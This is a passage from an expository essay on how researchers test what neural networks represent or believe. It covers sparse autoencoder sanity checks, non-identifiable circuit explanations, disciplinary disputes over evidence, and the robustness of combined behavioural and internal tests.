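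Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a handful, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers. The usual score does not reflect this difference, because a description as simple as "active on the word 'Tuesday'" can be accurate. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found something in a trained model. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing there.

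In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as in real networks. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

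They then used a real model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the network. In some versions, the directions stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Decoding concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
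| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are a serious problem for the measures, though a "partly random" version can still learn a good deal. One version let each direction move up to 37 degrees from where it started, so it could still pick up real structure.

### Many explanations for one network

Some researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, and then work out what each piece of the circuit does. Others start with a possible algorithm and search the network for activations that match its steps. They test the match by patching, which means swapping an activation and checking whether the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's does when they swap the corresponding step. An algorithm that passes this test is called a causal abstraction of the network.

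Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used both strategies on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to the network, all of which scored perfectly under patching. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such exhaustive searches also find explanations for random networks.

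Some of these explanations differ only slightly. In another XOR network, two of the successful formulas used the same units and differed only in whether a unit stood for "A or B" or "neither A nor B". But other explanations assigned the same step to different units, a conflict that relabelling cannot remove.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer spare units. These are toy networks, and nobody has shown that language models have the problem to the same degree, but there is no obvious reason why it would disappear in them.

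Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations fix it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example of an explanation that is not. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Someone who only watches the network, or removes A or B and sees no change, could conclude that it works through A, through B or through both. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because A and B are equally small. Forcing a unit to take a particular value does:

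| Experiment | Real output | Predicted if only A matters | Predicted if only B matters | Predicted if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Repeating the first two experiments a million times would not have settled the question. The last two settle it at once.

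Interventions are not enough, however, if researchers can match activations to an algorithm's steps in any way they like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be as complicated as needed, under a few assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. They also perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence, as in "Tom and Ann went out, and Tom gave a drink to". Those models could not do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the matching.

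The problem disappears if the matching has to be linear. Simpler matchings were also enough as training went on. A simple match is therefore better evidence than a complicated one, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The objection applies only weakly to Nanda and colleagues' experiments on Othello-GPT, because they changed a disc by adding a single fixed direction to the activations.

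### Four errors and their remedies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four errors that people tend to group together as unreliability. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one error may not help with another.

| Error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance | Sixteen voxels in a dead salmon | Correct for multiple tests, repeat with new data and random seeds, and report the uncertainty |
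| Poor fit: even the best explanation of the permitted kind is inaccurate | Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT | Report the remaining error and try another kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Thousands of accounts of one XOR network | Restrict the permitted explanations, intervene in more ways, or report all that remain |
| Measuring the wrong quantity | Decoding sentiment from BERT and concluding that BERT computes it | Compare with a suitable null system, or make a more modest claim |

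The remedy for non-identifiability depends on its source. If the method is so flexible that it can fit almost anything, researchers should restrict it, for example by requiring probes to be linear. If the network really has several routes to the same answer, restricting the method only hides them, and researchers need more targeted interventions. When the problem is measuring the wrong quantity, the choice of null system depends on what researchers want to find out. They can use a network with random parameters to test whether training mattered at all, or a partly trained copy to see when an ability appeared.

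### Showing that a part matters

If removing a transistor from the chip that runs Donkey Kong stops the game, then the game depends on that transistor, but we still don't know what the transistor does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

When researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in the zebra finch, a songbird, they immediately disrupt its singing, which suggests that the region produces part of the song. But when they destroy the region permanently, the bird soon sings normally again. Sudden silencing apparently upsets other regions that receive signals from this one, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

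The opposite error can occur in language models, where removing an attention head may barely change the answer even though the head is important in the intact model. Later parts of the network partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Some researchers call this self-repair the hydra effect.

Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a part's role by stating what operation it is supposed to perform and predicting the consequences in detail, including what should stay the same. Experiments on mice show how this can work. While a mouse waits to make a movement, both halves of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either half can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the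 other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one half.

Sahin and colleagues similarly checked how their signal for outdated information affected both later heads and the final answer. This is better evidence about the signal's role than a changed answer alone.

### Is there one right algorithm?

Some researchers think that a network implements a definite algorithm, whether or not anyone can find it. On this view, the thousands of explanations for an XOR network reveal a weakness in the tests, and better experiments would eliminate all but one. The microprocessor seems to support this view, because it has a single design, which engineers can look up, yet the methods of neuroscience failed to find it. In the example with units A and B, the right intervention also settled the matter.

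*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that its argument is compatible with this view. Anyone who wants to discover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, which is what identifiability requires. In the two-unit example, the researchers already knew which interventions to try. A large network may use different routes for different inputs, and finding the interventions that separate them is an unsolved problem.

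The microprocessor is also a special case because engineers designed it to a plan, so there is a fact about what each circuit is for, regardless of how well a description predicts its behaviour. Nobody planned the parts of a trained network, so it is less obvious that one description of them must be right. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network also made identical predictions, researchers could not use an experiment to choose between them. A researcher who only wanted to predict and control the network could use either.

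A definite answer may be easier to find at a more abstract level. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a model's algorithm stayed fairly constant during training while the heads that carried it out changed. Researchers might therefore be able to establish that a model represents Canberra as the capital of Australia, even if the evidence equally supports several accounts of which parts do so.

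## Does the choice of discipline change what counts as evidence?

Researchers have many ways to find out what a learned system believes or knows. Each depends on a comparison that rules out some other explanation of the result.

| Method | What researchers observe | Comparison that gives it force | Strongest claim it supports | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs of sentences | The probability of each sentence | A partner sentence that differs only in grammar | The model is sensitive to that grammatical difference | Treating every improbable sentence as ungrammatical |
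| False-belief stories | Where the model says a character will look | Matching stories in which the character's belief is true | The model can use what a character saw to predict behaviour in such stories | Mistaking a familiar story pattern for reasoning about beliefs |
| Changing a network's internal board | The next moves it predicts | Its predictions without the change | The network uses the board to choose moves | Assuming that it uses the board for other tasks too |
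| Offering an agent a choice of goals | Its first action | The same choice with a slightly different target | The agent's choices determine a model of its environment | Assuming that the agent plans with that model |
| Truth probes | How the probe classifies activations | New subjects, negated sentences and random networks | Information about truth is decodable | Taking the probe's output for the model's belief |
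| Implanting or removing a fact | Answers and activations after training | A copy of the model with different training | The training changed what the model accepts or can recall | Mistaking pretence for belief, or relearning for memory |
| Bets and stated probabilities | Choices and reported numbers | Choices left out of the fitting | The model acts as if it had one credence per case | Mistaking caution for doubt |
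| Running a method on a system with known workings | What the method reports | The known design | The method gives false alarms or misses things | Assuming that it makes the same mistakes on every system |

These methods come from different research traditions, so one might suspect that the evidence about a model depends on who is studying it. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Psychologists, computer scientists and neuroscientists accept different observations and controls.
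2. They reach opposite verdicts about the same system.
3. Those verdicts concern the same claim.

Even if all three are true, one side may have made a mistake. But a lasting conflict of this kind, with no obvious error on either side, would be a good reason to think disciplines set their own standards of evidence.

### Different habits and different assumptions

The disciplines have different habits, but they borrow freely from one another. The computer scientists who studied Othello-GPT altered its activations much as a neuroscientist might stimulate a brain, and an economist and a computer scientist used bets to measure credences. Some habits have practical causes. The companies behind many leading models keep the parameters private, so outsiders often have only behaviour to study, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. So a psychologist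 who tests such a model with stories may still think its activations are relevant.

*Evidence and Cognition* (Taylor and Williamson, 2022) distinguishes ordinary disagreements from a deeper kind. In an ordinary disagreement, researchers agree about which facts they can draw on but disagree about what those facts support. For example, the two sides of the grammar dispute accept the same probabilities but disagree about whether the probabilities reveal knowledge of grammar. In the deeper kind, researchers disagree about which facts they can draw on.

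Taylor and Williamson's examples come from the study of people. In 2017, Chen and colleagues reported that patterns of brain activity from watching a film returned when people described it from memory, and were similar across people. They concluded that people's brains organise memories in a common way. This conclusion assumes that brains contain representations of memories. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that basic forms of cognition involve representations, so they could accept the brain scans but not that description of them. The philosopher Paul Churchland denied that beliefs and desires exist. Psychologists often explain children's answers to false-belief stories by saying that children combine beliefs and desires to predict what someone will do, but on Churchland's view that statement cannot be evidence for anything.

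Researchers can disagree about what the same result from a network shows. A weighted sum of Othello-GPT's activations predicts who owns a disc. One researcher may take this as evidence that the network represents the disc as "mine". Another, who doubts that networks represent anything, would say only that the sum predicts who owns the disc.

Taylor and Williamson argue that a person's evidence is whatever they rationally grant for the purposes of an enquiry. Granting something means treating it as true while setting aside whether it is. Taylor and Williamson prefer this to the view that evidence is what a person knows, because scientists often rely on things they don't claim to know. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel explained how bees remember the way to nectar by assuming that their brains write data to a memory and read it back, as a computer does. Gallistel admitted that existing knowledge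 of the nervous system did not support this assumption, but it made the bees' behaviour much easier to explain. Other theorists grant instead that a different kind of network could perform the same function.

To be rational, people have to be consistent in what they grant, and they should use any reliable methods they have. What they grant can also depend on what they are doing. For example, an astrophysicist may grant Newton's laws when designing a house extension but not when doing research.

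To some extent, this allows each camp its own evidence. But Taylor and Williamson reply that their view is about evidence, not truth, so at most one side of a factual dispute is right, even if both are rational. The two sides also share a lot of evidence, including what each study reported. Taylor and Williamson also expect new data and better theories to make one side give up some of what it had granted. That expectation is less convincing when the dispute is about belief, because new data could settle whether a network has a certain internal state and people could still disagree about whether that state is a belief.

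These deeper disagreements do not follow disciplinary boundaries either. Churchland was a philosopher, and so was Jerry Fodor, who defended representations. Cognitive scientists also disagree about whether representations exist.

### Who disagrees with whom?

Some verdicts vary with discipline. In a 2024 survey by Fierro and colleagues, philosophers were less willing than computer scientists to say that language models knew anything. The gap remained when they were asked whether such models could know things in theory. Among the computer scientists, 55% said yes and 21% said no, while among the philosophers, 24% said yes and 33% said no. A general reluctance to credit non-humans with knowledge does not seem to be the main reason, since only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, although some respondents may have been thinking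 of animals.

But both groups have also been divided among themselves, and the most detailed disputes have been between people in the same field. Linguists and psychologists are on both sides of the grammar dispute, and computer scientists are on both sides of the one about Othello. Even researchers who all study the insides of networks can disagree. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss two teams that published seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of how the same model performed the same task.

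Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between such explanations by qualities that make them more likely to be true, such as simplicity and how well they predict data they were not built to fit. Simplicity can mean having few parts, having a short description, or being the output of a short computer program, and these measures may rank two explanations differently. So even researchers in the same discipline who study the same model with the same data still need to agree on what makes an explanation good.

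### Are they disagreeing about the same claim?

One way to tell whether two sides really disagree is to ask whether someone could accept both conclusions without contradiction. Both conclusions in the Othello dispute could be true, because a network could use its internal board to choose moves but not to learn new tasks. The two sides in the theory of mind argument also disagree less once they say whether they mean giving the same answers as people or reaching them in the same way.

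The same researchers can reach opposite verdicts on whether a model knows something by changing the definition of knowledge, as Fierro and colleagues did with one model's answers about platypuses.

The grammar dispute is harder to explain away, because both sides were discussing whether models such as davinci3 had learned certain rules of English. They disagreed about whether a model that cannot answer questions about grammar might still have learned those rules. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how a test relates to an ability, and researchers can investigate those assumptions.

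The third premise is therefore false for some of the best-known disputes. Where it is true, the disagreement need not come from a difference between disciplines. The remaining question, what kind of evidence researchers should want, has at least four answers.

### Is behaviour enough?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a person converses in writing with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that this proposal made a vague question practical and also implied that how a machine produces its answers does not matter if they are indistinguishable from a thinking person's.

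Turing defended the idea by pointing out that we cannot check what is going on in other people's minds either. Konigsberg replies that we have other evidence about people. When somebody says they are in pain, we know that they have a nervous system, that they learned the word "pain" as a child who sometimes got hurt, and that they evolved from animals for which pain was useful. All of this supports what they say. We know none of this about a chatbot, so we have to rely much more on its words.

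Konigsberg mainly argues that many processes can produce the same answer. A model might solve an arithmetic problem by working through it or by recalling a similar one. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell by more than 20 percentage points in some conditions. A system that had understood the problems should have ignored the extra sentence.

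Konigsberg compares current AI testing to behaviourism, the movement that discouraged psychologists from studying mental processes for much of the first half of the twentieth century. A 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler shows what psychologists gained by abandoning it. People in the experiment looked at pairs of drawings of three-dimensional shapes and judged whether the two shapes were the same or mirror images. They took about a second longer to answer for every 60 degrees that one shape was turned from the other. They seemed to be rotating one of the shapes in their minds.

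But Shepard and Metzler measured only behaviour, as did Shi and colleagues. Konigsberg describes tests like the one with the irrelevant sentence as going beyond the behavioural approach, but they still consist of asking questions and marking the answers. The argument against behavioural evidence is a good reason to distrust a score on one fixed set of questions, but a much weaker reason to distrust results from tests that researchers vary systematically to separate two explanations.

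In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behavioural experiments cannot distinguish between some rival theories of mental representation, because those theories predict exactly the same behaviour. Ned Block used the example of a lookup table to make the same point about machines.

### Do researchers have to look inside?

Konigsberg wants evidence about internal processes as well as behaviour. A stricter position would require finding the mechanism responsible for a belief to show that a system holds it. That standard would imply that nobody knew other people had beliefs before neuroscience, and perhaps that nobody knows it now.

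Researchers also need behaviour to interpret what they find inside a system. They can treat an activation pattern as a candidate for a belief about Australia's capital because it varies with the question and changing it changes the answer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) therefore describes behavioural and internal methods as complementary.

Looking inside a system can also mislead, because a probe may itself supply the information it appears to find. Davies and Khakzar give an extreme example. Engineers sometimes build a captioning system by attaching a language model to an image network whose parameters stay fixed, then training the language model to describe pictures. One could think of the language model as a huge probe of the image network. But a good caption would be poor evidence of what the image network had learned, since the language model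 could have supplied much of the information.

Konigsberg recognises that neural networks raise another problem, one that psychologists did not face when they abandoned behaviourism. Those psychologists already assumed that people had mental processes, and the question was how to study them. With neural networks, people also disagree about whether any of the computations should be called reasoning or belief. A complete description of the computations would not settle this disagreement unless researchers had first decided what counts as reasoning or belief.

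### Do the disciplines answer different questions?

Perhaps the disciplines seem to disagree because they are explaining different things. Researchers usually make this idea precise with David Marr's three levels of analysis. The *computational* level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the *algorithmic* level describes the procedure and representations the system uses, and the *implementation* level describes the parts that carry out that procedure.

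To study language models, Ku and colleagues recommend mathematical models of ideal behaviour at the computational level, methods from cognitive psychology at the algorithmic level, and methods from neuroscience at the implementation level.

One example from Ku and colleagues concerns OpenAI's GPT-4. When researchers asked it to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29. It also decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. Ku and colleagues explain both results at the computational level. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and the number 30 probably appears in text more often than 29, so the model tends to do better when the right answer is common.

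This explanation doesn't identify the procedure GPT-4 followed. A psychologist could look for the procedure by changing the lists and studying the mistakes, and a neuroscientist with access to the model could patch its activations to find the parts involved. All three explanations could be true together.

Marr's levels are a good way to separate questions, but the same evidence can bear on more than one level. Ku and colleagues use GPT-4's letter-counting errors to illustrate the computational level, but the errors are also evidence about its algorithm, because a reliable procedure for counting letters one by one should work as well for 29 as for 30. Two explanations at the same level can also conflict, like the two that Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss.

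Ku and colleagues accept that neural networks blur the line between two of Marr's levels, algorithm and implementation. Davies and Khakzar add that earlier researchers had applied Marr's levels to the training of a network. In that case "the algorithm" is the method that adjusts the parameters, and we learn very little from it about what the trained network represents.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

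Philosophers of medicine have discussed whether some claims need more than one kind of evidence. *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007) argues that health scientists establish causes using both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Each kind makes up for a weakness in the other. People who take a drug may recover more often only because they were healthier to begin with, and a drug with a well-understood mechanism may have another effect that cancels out the benefit. Other philosophers have objected that one kind of evidence is sometimes enough.

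A similar rule for learned systems would require both behavioural tests and interventions, because a model that answers correctly may be using a shortcut, and a component that affects one answer may contribute little to the model's behaviour in general.

Scientists also tend to trust a result more when several different methods agree on it, and philosophers call such a result *robust*. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin argued for the existence of atoms by showing that thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, gave similar values. Agreement between a psychologist's test and a neuroscientist's might seem persuasive for the same reason.

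How persuasive it should be depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes. The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of getting that result if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes's theorem then gives

odds after two results = odds before × ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Imagine 200 models, 100 of which believe a certain fact. The odds that a randomly chosen model believes the fact are even. A behavioural test passes 80 of the models with the belief and 20 of those without it, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. A probe passes 60 of the models with the belief and 20 of those without it, for a ratio of 3.

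If the tests are independent, a model that passes both has odds of 4 × 3 = 12 to 1, or a 92% chance, of having the belief. "Independent" here means what Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call conditional probabilistic independence. Among models that have the belief, those that pass one test must be no more likely than the rest to pass the other, and the same must be true among models that lack it. Over all 200 models, the tests will still tend to agree, because both respond to the belief.

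Suppose that some models without the belief pass the behavioural test because the fact sounds familiar, and that this familiarity also causes false positives on the probe. Of the 20 models that wrongly pass the behavioural test, the probe might then pass 10 instead of 4. It still passes 60% of the models that have the belief, so among models that passed the first test, those with the belief are only 60% ÷ 50% = 1.2 times as likely to pass the probe as those without it. The final odds that a model has the belief are 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83%.

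| Models that pass | With the belief | Without the belief | Share that have the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behavioural test | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Both tests, if independent | 48 | 4 | 92% |
| Both tests, if they share some errors | 48 | 10 | 83% |
| Both tests, if they share most errors | 48 | 15 | 76% |

In the last row, a model that passes the behavioural test becomes *less* likely to have the belief if it also passes the probe. Stegenga and Menon show that this can happen even if the two methods rely on different materials and theories. In every version of the example, 20 of the 100 models without the belief pass the probe, so researchers who checked each test's accuracy separately would not notice the problem.

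Biologists once made a similar mistake. In the 1950s and 1960s, they reported a new structure inside bacteria, called the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved in several ways, and even in living bacteria treated with a special stain. Others purified mesosomes and tried to work out their function. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created mesosomes, partly because newer ways of preserving bacteria gave different results.

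Two methods can support each other even if they share some assumptions. Stegenga and Menon worry only about shared assumptions that might well be wrong. For example, a behavioural test and a probe both assume that the computer runs the network correctly, but that assumption is unlikely to be wrong. If both use the same list of statements, a peculiarity of the list is more likely to distort both results.

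In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that experiments are diverse in the way that matters when each can rule out an explanation the earlier ones left open, and that independence is the wrong thing to look for. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that the movement was peculiar to that kind of pollen, but pollen from other plants moved too. So did powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, which ruled out the idea that the particles moved because they came from living things. These experiments meet Schupbach's standard, even though they had nearly everything in common, including the water and the method of suspending the particles, and many of the same problems could have affected all of them.

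Schupbach's account fits the research on learned systems well. Kosinski's true-belief stories were almost identical to his false-belief stories, but they ruled out the possibility that a model simply assumes characters are wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly showed that the plausibility of the claims could not fully explain why their probe agreed with the models' behaviour. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) discusses the limits of Schupbach's account when scientists compare theoretical models instead of experiments.

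Researchers still disagree about whether more varied evidence is generally better. Claveau and Grenier (2017) found enough exceptions to call the principle a rule of thumb at best. Claveau had also argued that making sources more independent can sometimes weaken the support they give a hypothesis. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that this result depends on how Claveau measured independence, and that the principle holds with a better measure.

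### How a theory of belief determines relevance

An observation is evidence about a hypothesis only if its probability depends on whether the hypothesis is true, so what counts as evidence depends on what the hypothesis means. "The model believes that Canberra is the capital" means different things on different accounts of belief, so the same observation can be relevant on one account and irrelevant on another. For example, discovering that a fluent chatbot was Block's lookup table would matter to a representationalist but not to someone who thinks belief is only outward behaviour.

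*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also argues that researchers need a formal account of what follows from having a belief before they can test whether it is useful to attribute beliefs to a model. Tests for deception already assume some such account, because saying something false counts as deception only if the speaker believes otherwise.

Ku and colleagues describe an example that uses only one discipline's methods. When asked directly whether women are poor at management, GPT-4 gave cautious answers and advised against stereotypes. Researchers then adapted a psychological test of unconscious associations and asked GPT-4 to match each word in a list with "Julia" or "Ben". It often matched "home" and "wedding" with Julia, and "management" and "salary" with Ben. Ku and colleagues add that such associations also affected models' later decisions.

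A dispositionalist, a representationalist and an interpretationist could agree about every answer GPT-4 gave and still apply different tests for whether it believes that women are worse managers. The dispositionalist would count the direct answers, the word associations and the decisions, and would probably call this an in-between case of belief. The representationalist could object that associating two words doesn't require taking a proposition to be true. Pairing "salt" with "pepper", for example, doesn't express a belief. The interpretationist would ask whether attributing the belief to GPT-4 makes its decisions easier to predict than attributing only a habit of association.

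A researcher's discipline probably affects which account of belief seems natural. An economist who is used to inferring beliefs from choices may see little need to look for an internal state, while a neuroscientist may think finding one is the goal. But two psychologists who hold different accounts can disagree about whether a probe's results are evidence of belief, and either may agree with a computer scientist who shares their account.

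Even a dispositionalist, who denies that a belief is an internal state, has a reason to look inside a model, because its internal states may help predict what it will do in untested situations. Suppose a model has always said that Canberra is Australia's capital, but researchers find that it looks up the answer one way for quiz questions and another way for travel advice. Its past answers wouldn't reveal this difference, which would be a reason to check the travel advice separately before concluding that the model has one stable belief about the capital.
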